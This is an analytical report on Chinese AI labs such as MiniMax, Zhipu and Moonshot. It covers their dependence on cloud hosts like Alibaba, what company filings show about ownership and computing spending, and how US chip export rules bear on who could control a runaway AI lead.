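# Chinese AI labs and the clouds that host them: who could command a lead

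## The labs, their hosts and what command of a lead would mean

Several of China's leading AI labs rent most or all of the computers they use to build and run their models from cloud providers. These providers own data centres and sell access to the chips inside. Some belong to Chinese technology conglomerates that also own shares in the labs. Others belong to Huawei, the state telecom operators or local governments. US export controls limit which chips any of these providers can buy.

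Suppose that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, builds a system far ahead of every rival and runs it in the data centres of Alibaba, which owns part of Moonshot. The founders want to keep the system for their own research, but a ministry wants it for state projects first. Can Alibaba, or the ministry acting through Alibaba, make the founders comply because Alibaba owns the machines? Or could the ministry make them comply just as easily if Moonshot owned every chip?

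### Labs that rent and labs that own

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. China has perhaps ten, and they differ in whose computers they use.

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and is the oldest of the independent labs. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, according to a profile by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 with a market value of $7 billion, which had risen to $65 billion by mid-July. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million. MiniMax, a Shanghai company whose founder came from the computer-vision firm SenseTime, listed the same month. Its largest earner is Talkie, a companion app. Moonshot reached a valuation of $20 billion in May 2026 and was soon seeking $30 billion, according to *Moonshot AI eyes US$30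 billion valuation as China's AI race intensifies* (Jiang, 2026). A former Microsoft executive founded StepFun, a smaller Shanghai lab, in 2023, and its backers include Tencent and Shanghai state capital.

These labs rent computing power because they can't afford to build enough of their own. Brookings, the Washington think tank, puts Alibaba's planned AI investment at more than $53 billion over three years, and says Chinese start-ups are short of computing power because of both export controls and a lack of capital. Zhipu's entire 2025 revenue would cover a little over two days of Alibaba's planned spending. The prospectuses that Zhipu and MiniMax published before listing are consistent with this. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a newsletter's close reading of them, found that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, which the company calls a "light-asset" strategy. Zhipu bought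 computing hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud providers.

Alibaba's Qwen team, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all have data centres within their own conglomerates, even if they sometimes rent more from outside. DeepSeek has no conglomerate behind it, but it has its own clusters because it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought Nvidia chips in bulk for trading research. If officials can steer DeepSeek as readily as they can steer Moonshot, which rents its machines, then their influence does not come from labs' reliance on rented machines.

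### The hosts

A host is the company that runs the data centres and chips on which a lab trains or serves its models. Most possible hosts in China also make models that compete with those of the labs they would host.

| Host | Who owns it | Models of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | Qwen |
| Tencent Cloud | Tencent | Hunyuan |
| Baidu AI Cloud | Baidu | Ernie |
| Volcano Engine | ByteDance | Doubao |
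| Huawei Cloud | Huawei, formally employee-owned | Pangu |
| Clouds of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom | The central state, through listed subsidiaries | Several, mostly for business and government clients |
| Local computing centres | City or provincial governments, often with a company as operator | Usually none |

Investor-hosts and state-linked clouds are the two kinds of host that matter most to who could command a lead. An investor-host owns shares in the lab as well as the machines the lab runs on. Alibaba is the main example, and Tencent has also invested in several labs. ChinaTalk points out the oddity that the giants' own AI teams compete with start-ups the giants invest in. A conglomerate may therefore want a lab it hosts to do well, but not so well that the lab ruins the conglomerate's own models. A state-linked cloud is a cloud or computing centre that a state company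 or local government owns or controls, so officials, at least on paper, do not need to persuade a private host to act. Many of these centres run Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

Hosting is only one of the ties between labs and the state. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report meant to warn American companies about Chinese models, says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers sustain heavy losses. The state is also a customer. Zhipu installs models on clients' own machines, which public bodies prefer for privacy. ChinaTalk calculates that telecom companies and other public-sector clients supplied 43% of Zhipu's revenue from these installations in the first nine months of 2025. One of Zhipu's two biggest customers that year was almost certainly a provincial branch of China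 Telecom. Officials could therefore use future contracts to put pressure on Zhipu, without using its hosting.

### Weights, training and inference

A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The lab runs large amounts of text and other data through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, write code or use tools, so the lab needs its host again after the first big run. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, is a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

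Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Answering one request takes far fewer chips than training, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and serving millions of users can take as many chips as training did.

Whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running a model at scale takes far more hardware than copying it. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, though, a host must hold all of them in the memory of its chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of such memory, so a single working copy needs three servers.

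Moonshot has published those weights as open weights, which anyone may download. A host therefore has no reason to steal them, and a Chinese cloud that cut Moonshot off would not stop others from running the model. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American-built infrastructure already gives such models a platform. The question of who could command a lead therefore concerns models whose weights a lab keeps to itself. Chinese labs have so far published most of their best work, but a lab with a decisive advantage would have an obvious reason to stop. The government might also prevent publication. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models.

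### What a takeoff lead is

Labs already use their models to write code and run experiments. If the models become good enough at this work, a lab with a better model will do research faster, which will help it build a still better model. A takeoff lead is an advantage that grows quickly in this way, possibly until rivals cannot catch up.

A lab six months ahead of an equally fast rival would extend its lead if its models doubled its research speed and the rival's models didn't speed up the rival's research. Over the next year, the leader would make two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower one, so the gap would grow from six months to eighteen, measured at that pace. If the leader's speed kept rising, the gap would widen faster still. Whether AI research would behave like this is disputed, because experiments take time and chips however good the ideas are, and followers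 can copy what leaders publish.

Much of the extra speed would come from running thousands of copies of the model as programmers and researchers, which is inference, and from testing their ideas, which takes more training runs. A lab at the start of a takeoff would therefore need much more computing than before, without interruption. If it rented that computing, it would depend most heavily on its host just when the model was most worth controlling.

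### Denial, access and direction

To say that a host "controls" a lab can mean at least three things.

Denial is the power to cut off computing. Alibaba Cloud, for instance, might suspend Moonshot's account in the middle of a training run. Access is the power to see or copy the model, as when technicians at a state telecom operator copy a lab's unpublished weights from storage and hand them to a security agency. Direction is the power to decide what the lab does with the model: an official tells Zhipu to set its best system to finding flaws in foreign software, and Zhipu does it. (All three examples are invented.)

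A host with the power to cut off a lab does not necessarily have the other two powers. It can try to direct the lab by threatening to cut it off, but the threat works only if the lab has nowhere else to go and the host would really carry it out. Both labs in ChinaTalk's study bought from a changing range of cloud suppliers, and MiniMax's included companies based in Singapore. A single private host has little leverage over such a lab. If it carried out the threat, it would also lose the rent, perhaps much of the value of its shares, and the lead itself, which is presumably what it wanted. The state is in a stronger position in one respect, since it could press every host in China to cut off the lab at once, leaving it with only foreign machines. But if the lab still refused, the state would have to accept the damage from carrying out the threat.

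A host that can shut off a lab's machines cannot necessarily read what is on them. If the lab encrypts its data well, the host may find the data hard to read. How far encryption protects a model while it is running is an important technical question.

Access yields a copy of the model as it was on one day. In the example of the two labs, a copy taken from the leader is two months out of date, by the old measure, after one month. The lab keeps its staff, data and unwritten know-how, and can carry on as before, perhaps without ever noticing the theft. But a stolen model that can do AI research is worth much more than a stolen product, because a conglomerate or a state with its own chips could use it to begin its own acceleration from nearly the same point. So access might end a lab's monopoly on a lead without giving any say over what the lab does.

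Direction does not depend on either of the others. A government can direct a company without controlling its servers, through regulators, licences, contracts and its hold over the founders, who live in the country and can be arrested there. A host is useful for this only if it adds speed, secrecy or an option that still works when the founders refuse. When the government acts through a private host, officials must get the host to act and the host must then get the lab to act, and either step can fail.

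### How far ahead anyone is now

No Chinese lab has a takeoff lead today, and on most broad measures the best Chinese models are still behind the best American ones. They came closest in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had scored the new Kimi at 55 on its index. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was higher, at 58. Rankings on this index change quickly, however. The previous Kimi fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

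Most estimates in months are less flattering. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a news analysis from late November, reports that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months. In May, CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV, found the leading Chinese open-weight models level with closed models that were four to seven months older. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months. The gap may be smaller in cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software exploits about as well as an American model that, five months earlier, its maker had judged too dangerous to release.

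These numbers are less precise than they look. Labs release models in jumps, so there is seldom an American model with exactly the same score to count from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 shows that the estimated gap depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American model above, the next one below, or a smooth line through them all. Percentages are less useful still, because they don't show how long a gap would take to close. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent. All the estimates also leave out anything the labs on either side have not released. About the most we can conclude from them is that the gap is four to nine months, with near parity on some tests.

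A Chinese lead over the whole world is therefore hypothetical, though not remote if a few months can separate third place from first. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that this is right, the recent catching up is weak evidence that Chinese labs will pull ahead, because a lab cannot get far ahead of a model mainly by imitating it. A lead by one Chinese lab over the others is closer, and it would be enough to give a host or a ministry a reason to fight for control.

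### What the evidence can settle

Nobody has yet had to command a Chinese takeoff lead, so the evidence is indirect, and each kind has gaps. Company filings are the most reliable source on money because false statements in them carry legal penalties. They show who owns a lab's shares and how much it pays for computing. But MiniMax's prospectus identifies its suppliers by letters instead of names, and there is much less information on Moonshot, which was only reportedly considering a listing in July (Hsiao, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes Hong Kong listing*). A large computing bill suggests that a lab depends on its supplier, but it doesn't prove that the supplier gives the lab orders.

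US export rules determine which chips a Chinese host may lawfully buy. Most of what is known about which chips hosts have bought, and which labs use them, comes from press reports, many of which rely on unnamed sources. Technical papers can establish that engineers trained a certain model on a certain chip. They are weaker evidence of what a lab does day to day, because companies choose which successes to write up, and both Huawei and its customers have reason to make independence from Nvidia look easy.

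How hosting works helps show what a cloud operator could do to a tenant at short notice, whatever the contract allows. Chinese law helps show what officials may demand, but not how often they do so or whether a company can quietly stall. Past interventions are the best evidence of what officials and conglomerates are willing to do, but most involved companies such as payment firms and ride-hailing apps, and none involved a lab with a runaway lead. The record also includes only cases that became public, so it would miss a lab that gave in after one phone call.

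## What company filings show about ownership and cloud spending

Of the independent labs, MiniMax has the best-documented tie to a cloud host. Alibaba owns more than 10% of MiniMax and also rents it computing power, and Hong Kong's listing rules require a company to disclose its dealings with a shareholder that large. Zhipu discloses how much of its budget it spends on computing, but less about whom it pays. The main evidence on Moonshot is Alibaba's annual report, supplemented by press coverage.

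### MiniMax's bill from Alibaba Cloud

MiniMax first used Alibaba Cloud in 2022 and spent about $40,000 there that year. It spent $75.9 million there in 2025 and almost the same amount in the first six months of 2026. Most of these figures appear in *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular in which MiniMax asks shareholders to let it spend more with Alibaba. The figure for research spending in 2026 comes from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

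| Period | Purchases from Alibaba Cloud | Research and development spending | Purchases relative to research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.04m | $10.6m | 0.4% |
| 2023 | $3.1m | $70.0m | 4% |
| 2024 | $10.0m | $189.0m | 5% |
| 2025 | $75.9m | $252.8m | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | $75.6m | $296.9m | 25% |

In 2025, MiniMax's research spending and its cost of sales, which includes running models for customers, together rose by about $96 million. Its purchases from Alibaba rose by $66 million, so Alibaba received more than two-thirds of the increase. MiniMax had compared several cloud providers and chosen to give Alibaba a larger share of its business, citing price, technical compatibility and stable service.

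This is some evidence that a lab can change its mix of hosts within a year. But MiniMax was moving to a host that was willing to sell, and it could take its time. It would be harder to leave a hostile host in a hurry, when other hosts may have few good chips to spare.

MiniMax's revenue falls far short of its costs. Its revenue in 2025 was $79.0 million, and Alibaba's bill alone equaled 96% of that. Investors covered the shortfall. MiniMax held $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June 2026, and in July it raised about $2.0 billion more by selling shares and convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. It had pledged none of its assets, so Alibaba has no collateral to seize over an unpaid debt. MiniMax also has the money to pay a different host if it can find one with enough chips.

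### Where the $300 million cap comes from

Because Alibaba is both a supplier to MiniMax and a large shareholder in it, the two companies must cap what MiniMax may buy from Alibaba Cloud each year. They agreed on the first caps in December 2025, shortly before MiniMax listed. By the end of June 2026, MiniMax had used 65.7% of that year's cap, and the companies signed a new agreement on 26 August.

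| Year | Cap agreed in December 2025 | Cap agreed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $115m | $300m |
| 2027 | $125m | $400m |
| 2028 | $135m | $500m |

Gram Capital, the independent adviser that reviewed the deal for MiniMax's outside shareholders, calculated that purchases in 2026 would come to $304.1 million, and so found a cap of $300 million reasonable. Its letter gives the ingredients and the total without printing every step. The following is a reconstruction from those figures, not the adviser's own working:

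1. MiniMax bought $75.6 million of services in the first half of 2026. Doubled to cover the whole year, that is $151.2 million.
2. MiniMax set aside 80% of the money it raised in July, or $1,620.7 million, for AI infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027. Spread over 17.5 months, that adds $92.6 million a month to its research spending.
3. In 2025 purchases from Alibaba were equal to 30% of research spending. If Alibaba receives 30% of the new money too, it gets $27.8 million more each month.
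4. About 5.5 months of 2026 remained after the July fundraising, and 5.5 times $27.8 million is $152.9 million.
5. Adding $151.2 million and $152.9 million gives $304.1 million.

The 5.5 months in step 4 is an inference, but it fits the date of the fundraising and produces the adviser's total exactly.

The cap went up because MiniMax had raised a great deal of money, rather than because it had decided to depend more on Alibaba. Under the higher cap, MiniMax could spend $224 million with Alibaba in the second half of the year, or about $37 million a month, three times the monthly figure for the first half. But in the calculation, MiniMax's whole research budget grows almost as fast, from $49 million a month to about $142 million, and Alibaba's bill would be equal to 26% of the larger budget. The cap also depends on the ratio used. If the 25% from the first half of 2026 replaces the 30% from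 2025, the same steps give about $281 million.

The caps for 2027 and 2028 may well prove too low. They allow for growth of 33% and then 25%, in line with the 34% rise in research spending in 2025. But research spending in the first half of 2026 was 139% higher than a year earlier, and the caps agreed in December lasted only eight months.

MiniMax has not promised to spend the full $300 million allowed by the cap, and the published terms do not require Alibaba to have $300 million worth of computing available.

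### How much of MiniMax's computing Alibaba supplies

The 30% compares Alibaba's bill with MiniMax's research spending, and the two cover different costs, so it does not measure Alibaba's share of MiniMax's computing. The bill covers inference for customers as well as training, while research spending includes salaries and leaves out much of the cost of serving customers.

In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's research spending and cost of sales totaled $392.6 million. Subtracting its entire payroll of $68.9 million leaves about $324 million, and Alibaba's $75.6 million is 23% of that. If most of the $324 million went on computing, Alibaba supplied about a quarter of MiniMax's computing and other hosts supplied the rest. Any spending on data or app store fees would make the computing total smaller and Alibaba's share larger. Still, Alibaba would have to be a much bigger supplier than this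 rough estimate suggests to stop MiniMax's work by itself. If Alibaba cut it off, MiniMax would more likely be delayed by months than shut down.

The filings show almost nothing about the other hosts. MiniMax has to disclose what it pays Alibaba because Alibaba is a large shareholder, but it has no such duty for a supplier that owns few or none of its shares. Alibaba is therefore prominent in the filings partly because of the disclosure rules, and another host could be selling MiniMax more computing than Alibaba does.

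### Shares, votes and the board

Alibaba's stake in MiniMax fell from 13.66% before the listing to 11.36% in August 2026, while MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba grew. MiniMax had issued new shares to other investors in the meantime. Its July sale of 35.6 million shares was enough on its own to reduce a holding of Alibaba's size from 12.6% of the company to 11.4%.

Alibaba's share of the votes in MiniMax is even smaller than its share of the stock, because MiniMax has two classes of shares, one with a single vote each and one with ten. The founder, Yan Junjie, holds 74.1 million of the ten-vote shares, while Alibaba's 39.7 million shares all carry one vote.

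| Holder | Share of the company | Share of votes on ordinary matters |
|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie | 22.65% | about 69% |
| Alibaba | 11.36% | about 3.7% |

(The vote percentages are calculated from the share counts in the circular.) Even if every outside shareholder voted with Alibaba, Yan would still win by a wide margin, except on a short list of reserved matters where Hong Kong's rules give every share one vote. These include changes to the company's constitution, the appointment or removal of independent directors and auditors, and a voluntary winding-up. Yan has about twice as many votes as Alibaba on these matters, but not a majority. None of them concerns what MiniMax trains or whom it lets use its models.

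Under the same listing rules, however, Yan's extra votes would lapse if he died or left the board. With one vote per share, his share of the votes would fall from 69% to about 19%, while Alibaba's would rise to nearly 10%. MiniMax's president, Yun Yeyi, who has 7 million ten-vote shares of her own, would have about 17%, and no single holder would control the company. Yan's extra votes therefore protect MiniMax from its other shareholders but give little protection against a government able to force him off the board, which would not need Alibaba's shares or data centres to do so.

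Alibaba holds one of the nine seats on MiniMax's board. Its appointee, Chen Yingjie, is a managing director in Alibaba's strategic investment department and has no executive role at MiniMax. He abstained when the board voted on the new agreements with Alibaba because of his employer's interest in them. Yan, who is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer, sits on the board with three other executives, and Chen alone cannot outvote them. But he can expect to hear about budgets, fundraising and major plans before the public does, which would help Alibaba notice early if MiniMax were pulling ahead.

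Alibaba has shown no sign of wanting to sell its stake in MiniMax. According to *MiniMax解禁在即 阿里、米哈游两大战略股东表示长期看好* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, Alibaba and the games company miHoYo, MiniMax's two largest strategic shareholders, said that they believed in its prospects and would stay with it. The report appeared shortly before 9 July, when some early shareholders became free to sell. The shareholders' statement of intent doesn't bind either company.

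### How the listing rules limit an investor-host

Hong Kong regulates connected transactions because a large shareholder may be able to make a company buy from it at inflated prices, at the other shareholders' expense. The rules generally count anyone with 10% or more of a company's votes as a connected person. MiniMax treats Alibaba as one because it holds 11.36%. The status extends to Alibaba Cloud, so its regular dealings with MiniMax are continuing connected transactions. If the annual amount is large enough, measured by several ratios with a 5% threshold, the company must disclose the deal, send shareholders a circular, obtain independent advice and win a vote in which the connected party takes no part.

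Each year, MiniMax's independent directors must also review the transactions, and its auditors must report whether the company has kept to the agreed prices and caps. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), an announcement from the same day as the circular, sets out internal procedures. Staff must compare Alibaba's prices with those of at least two unconnected providers before a new transaction and twice a year after that, and the finance team checks spending against the caps every month.

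Gram Capital tested the price checks by comparing one randomly chosen purchase from each of the first three quarters of 2026 with two similar purchases from unconnected providers. Alibaba's terms were no worse. Three purchases are a very small sample of a relationship worth tens of millions of dollars, but the result suggests that Alibaba was not using its shareholding to overcharge. The comparison also confirms that MiniMax was buying comparable services elsewhere.

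On 15 September, MiniMax's shareholders approved the new caps on cloud purchases with 99.99% of votes in favour, according to the official notice of the results, *于2026年9月15日（星期二）举行的股东特别大会的投票表决结果* (2026). Alibaba abstained, as the rules require. Yan was free to vote because he has no personal interest in the contract, and his shares accounted for about 81% of the votes cast, enough to carry the motion alone. His support was not needed, though, because 99.96% of votes from holders of one-vote shares were in favour. Those holders did not automatically approve every motion, since 8.4% of their votes at the same meeting went against giving the directors a general power to issue more shares, a motion that Yan was not allowed to support.

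If MiniMax began to pull far ahead and suddenly needed much more computing, these rules would slow it down a little at one host, Alibaba. Only 20 days passed between the August agreement and the vote, and with Yan in favour the outcome was almost certain. But Alibaba would have to sign any new agreement, so it could limit MiniMax's growth on its machines by refusing to raise the cap, without switching anything off. The rules do not cap purchases from unconnected hosts, so MiniMax could send the extra work to them.

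The rules cover price, volume and disclosure. They neither require Alibaba to keep supplying MiniMax with computing nor limit what Alibaba's technicians may see. The disclosure may not last, either. At the September meeting, shareholders authorized the directors to issue up to 69.8 million more shares. If the directors issued all of them and Alibaba bought none, Alibaba's stake would fall to 9.46%. Alibaba would then probably no longer count as a connected person, and MiniMax could stop publishing what it pays. MiniMax said in August that it had no concrete plan to use this authority.

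Alibaba also pays MiniMax, though very little so far. MiniMax sells Alibaba access to its models through an API, which lets Alibaba's software send requests to them. Alibaba paid about $341,000 for this in 2025 and $502,000 in the first half of 2026, when MiniMax was paying Alibaba roughly 150 times as much. The August agreements raised the caps on these sales too, from $0.65 million to $7.5 million for 2026 and from $1.5 million to $33 million for 2028. MiniMax expects Alibaba to build its text and reasoning models into Alibaba's own software and to use its speech models in Alibaba's media services. If that happens, Alibaba will have another reason to keep MiniMax running. But Alibaba could readily use its own Qwen models instead, and sales of this size seem unlikely to restrain it in a fight over a decisive lead.

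### Zhipu: a larger computing bill and a more varied set of owners

Computing made up more than 70% of Zhipu's research and development spending in the first half of 2025. Unlike MiniMax's 30%, this figure covers computing from all of the company's suppliers, so it measures how much Zhipu needs hosts in general, not whether it depends on any one of them. ChinaTalk found that Zhipu's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud providers, which suggests it uses several hosts.

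Zhipu was buying its own hardware in 2022 and 2023, and its shift away from that has probably weakened its position against hosts as a group. A lab that owns servers can keep using them after a dispute with a supplier. Zhipu may still have the older machines, but they would be a poor substitute for the computing that now takes up most of its research budget. But Zhipu builds its platform to work across different clouds and types of chip, partly because its customers have such varied equipment, and this should make it easier to switch hosts, at least for inference. Training is harder to move because engineers tune a large run closely to the machines it uses.

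Before Zhipu listed, its investors included Alibaba, Tencent, Ant Group, Meituan and Xiaomi, as well as state investors from several cities. In March 2025 alone, it took money from state-owned companies in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Alibaba and Tencent compete with each other, and both run clouds that could host Zhipu.

State investors can have different goals, so their combined holdings should not be treated as a single stake held by the Chinese state. City governments often invest to attract offices, jobs and tax revenue, and they compete for the same companies. Hangzhou may want Zhipu to expand there and care little about which ministry gets to use its best model. In an emergency the central government could tell all of these investors how to vote, but it could also go directly to Zhipu's managers, which would be faster than calling a shareholders' meeting.

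Public money may matter more to Zhipu as revenue than as investment, because customers can decline to renew, while shareholders cannot easily take back what they paid for their shares. China Telecom would have two forms of leverage over Zhipu if it were both a major customer and a major host, but the evidence shows only that one of its branches was probably a customer.

### Moonshot and Alibaba's cloud credits

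Alibaba's largest known purchase of shares in an independent lab was in Moonshot. Alibaba's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in March 2024 says it invested roughly $0.8 billion for about 36% of Moonshot. According to press reports, nearly half of that was in cloud credits instead of cash.

A cloud credit is a prepaid balance that the holder can spend only with the cloud provider that issued it. If credits made up 45% of the investment, Moonshot would have received about $440 million in cash and $360 million to spend at Alibaba Cloud. By comparison, MiniMax spent $89 million there from 2022 through 2025.

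The arrangement suits both sides. A young lab would spend much of its cash on computing anyway. Each $100 of cloud credits costs Alibaba less than $100 to provide, and the company gains a customer that helps to fill its data centres.

Credits also make it costly to leave. Moonshot could not use its remaining Alibaba credits at Tencent Cloud, so switching would mean paying cash for computing it had already obtained in exchange for shares. As it used the credits, its engineers would store data with Alibaba and adapt their software to Alibaba's systems, which would make moving harder. The credits also make a threat to cut off service more serious, because a lab that relies on them would lose both its machines and the means to replace them, while a lab that pays in cash would still have money to rent elsewhere.

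This hold weakens with time. At the rate labs now spend, $360 million does not last long. MiniMax paid Alibaba almost nothing in 2023 but may spend $300 million with it in 2026 alone. Moonshot has probably used most or all of its credits, and it has since raised money at far higher valuations. Reports about the Nvidia chips it now rents are better evidence of who hosts it today than the form of an investment made more than two years ago.

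A stake of 36% is also a different matter from Alibaba's 11% of MiniMax. Company law in both mainland China and the Cayman Islands, where many Chinese start-ups have their parent company, generally requires a two-thirds majority for the most important decisions, such as rewriting a company's constitution. A shareholder with more than a third of the votes can therefore block them. If Alibaba's shares carried votes in proportion to their number, 36% was just enough for this. But it would have lost the block as soon as Moonshot sold new shares amounting to about 7.5% of the enlarged company and Alibaba bought none. Three rounds in which others bought 10% each would have taken Alibaba from 36% to 26%. (These rounds are invented to show how dilution works.)

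Alibaba's current stake in Moonshot is uncertain. Moonshot has raised money several times since early 2024, and by May 2026 its valuation had reached $20 billion, about nine times what Alibaba's purchase implied. Alibaba may have joined some of those rounds and kept part of its position. Start-up investors also often negotiate vetoes and board seats by contract, which can matter more than the size of their shareholding. Moonshot's shareholder agreements are private, and as of July 2026 it was only reported to be considering a Hong Kong listing. To list, it would have to disclose its main shareholders in a listing document. If Alibaba still owned 10% or more, the connected-transaction rules would also require Moonshot to publish what it buys from Alibaba Cloud.

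Even a blocking stake would have limited use in a struggle over a lead. A shareholder with one can stop a merger or a change to the company's constitution, but can't tell researchers what to work on or make the founders hand over model weights. If Alibaba's contract lets it veto fundraising, its most useful power as an owner might be to refuse consent when Moonshot needs money quickly.

### Tencent, Baidu and the state funds

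Tencent has invested more widely than Alibaba, backing Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun, but its stakes are smaller as far as public records show. MiniMax's list of major shareholders covers those with at least 5% of its one-vote shares, and Tencent is not on it. Any stake Tencent still has in MiniMax would therefore carry at most little more than 1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A stake that small does not make Tencent a connected person, so MiniMax could buy a great deal from Tencent Cloud without having to disclose it.

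Having both investors probably helps the labs. If Alibaba threatened to cut off Moonshot, Tencent would have a commercial reason to host it, because Tencent owns shares in Moonshot and wants cloud customers. Each investor therefore limits what the other can do in an ordinary business dispute.

There is little evidence that Baidu hosts an independent frontier lab, though it has a large cloud business and could do so. It doesn't appear among MiniMax's major shareholders, and it has no known investment in a leading independent lab comparable to Alibaba's in Moonshot. Baidu matters mainly as an alternative cloud provider that a lab could move to.

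The influence of state funds is harder to judge. They have invested in Zhipu and StepFun. No state fund appears by name on MiniMax's list of major shareholders, although smaller holdings would not show up there. MiniMax also shows how little control ordinary shares may give. Its public shareholders other than Alibaba together own 62% of the company but have about 20% of the votes on ordinary matters. If a ministry bought all those shares, Yan would still outvote it. State funds may have more influence through funding, since a lab that expects to need another round from one has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

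### What the filings leave out

The filings don't identify most hosts. MiniMax's prospectus, for example, labels suppliers by letter, so it shows what share of its supplies the lab bought from "Supplier A" but not whether Supplier A is a private conglomerate, a state telecom operator or a company that rents chips from one of them. Who could command a lead depends largely on which kind of company the host is.

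Readers can also infer little about chips from these amounts. If MiniMax had spent all of the $75.6 million it paid Alibaba in the first half of 2026 on renting AI chips around the clock, it could have rented about 8,700 chips at $2 per chip per hour, or about 4,350 at $4. (Both prices are illustrative.) But some of the money went on storage, networking and other services, and the filings don't give a breakdown. They also don't specify whether the chips are Nvidia's or Huawei's, or where they are. Alibaba Cloud has data centres in several countries, and MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in that half-year, so some of the machines may well be abroad. Being abroad could make them harder for a Chinese official to reach and easier for a foreign government.

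The filings also don't show everyone who has a copy of a lab's models. MiniMax licenses some of its models to business customers, who run them on their own systems, and Zhipu does the same on a larger scale. Neither company would likely license a model that gave it a decisive lead, but the weights of their ordinary products could leak from several places besides the cloud host.

The largest gap in the public record is in the contracts. MiniMax's agreement with Alibaba Cloud runs until the end of 2028. Its dates, caps and pricing method are public, and the prices are Alibaba's standard rates "from time to time". The published summary does not cover how much notice Alibaba must give before ending service, whether MiniMax has priority when chips are scarce, or when Alibaba's staff may look at stored data. Gram Capital based its opinion partly on the directors' assurance that there were no undisclosed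 side agreements.

In the circular, MiniMax gives its growing need for cloud security and data centre operation and maintenance as one reason for spending more with Alibaba. It is therefore buying part of its protection from the company that runs the machines, and such protection is designed mainly to keep out third parties. The circular also repeats the prospectus's warning that cloud providers may restrict MiniMax's access or end their contracts with it. MiniMax expects that this would cause temporary interruptions and extra costs while it looked for another provider.

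## Nvidia chips: what US rules allow and what labs are reported to rent

MiniMax's filings don't specify whose chips it rents or which country they are in. Since 2022 the US has made it hard to ship the best Nvidia chips to China, but it generally let Chinese companies rent the same chips elsewhere until 19 November 2026, when it stopped allowing much of this. Before then, a lab on bad terms with Alibaba, or wary of a ministry, could move its work to a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia.

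### The chip rules from 2022 to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The first version covered chips that were both very fast at arithmetic and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The 2023 revision dropped the connection-speed test, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, a Hopper chip with plenty of memory but only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so it runs finished models well but is slow at training new ones.

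In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which halted sales. That summer it agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the policy in January 2026. BIS now reviews applications to ship the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China case by case, whereas it previously presumed that it would refuse them. The change does not cover Blackwell chips.

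The Federal Register text lists the conditions on the licences. A seller may ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to US customers. The buyer must screen remote users of its chips and keep out anyone US rules bar.

Each of these openings helped companies that could buy thousands of chips at once. The conglomerates could stock up while the A800, H800 and H20 were legal, but Moonshot started only in 2023, and MiniMax's entire research budget for 2022 was $10.6 million. Even now a US licence doesn't guarantee a sale, because Chinese officials have at times told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. Most of the legal Nvidia chips a start-up could find inside China are probably in conglomerates' data centres.

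### Zhipu's place on the Entity List

In January 2025 BIS put Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, a register of organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. BIS said it did so because Zhipu's AI research helps modernise China's military. Zhipu rejected this and said the listing would do it little harm.

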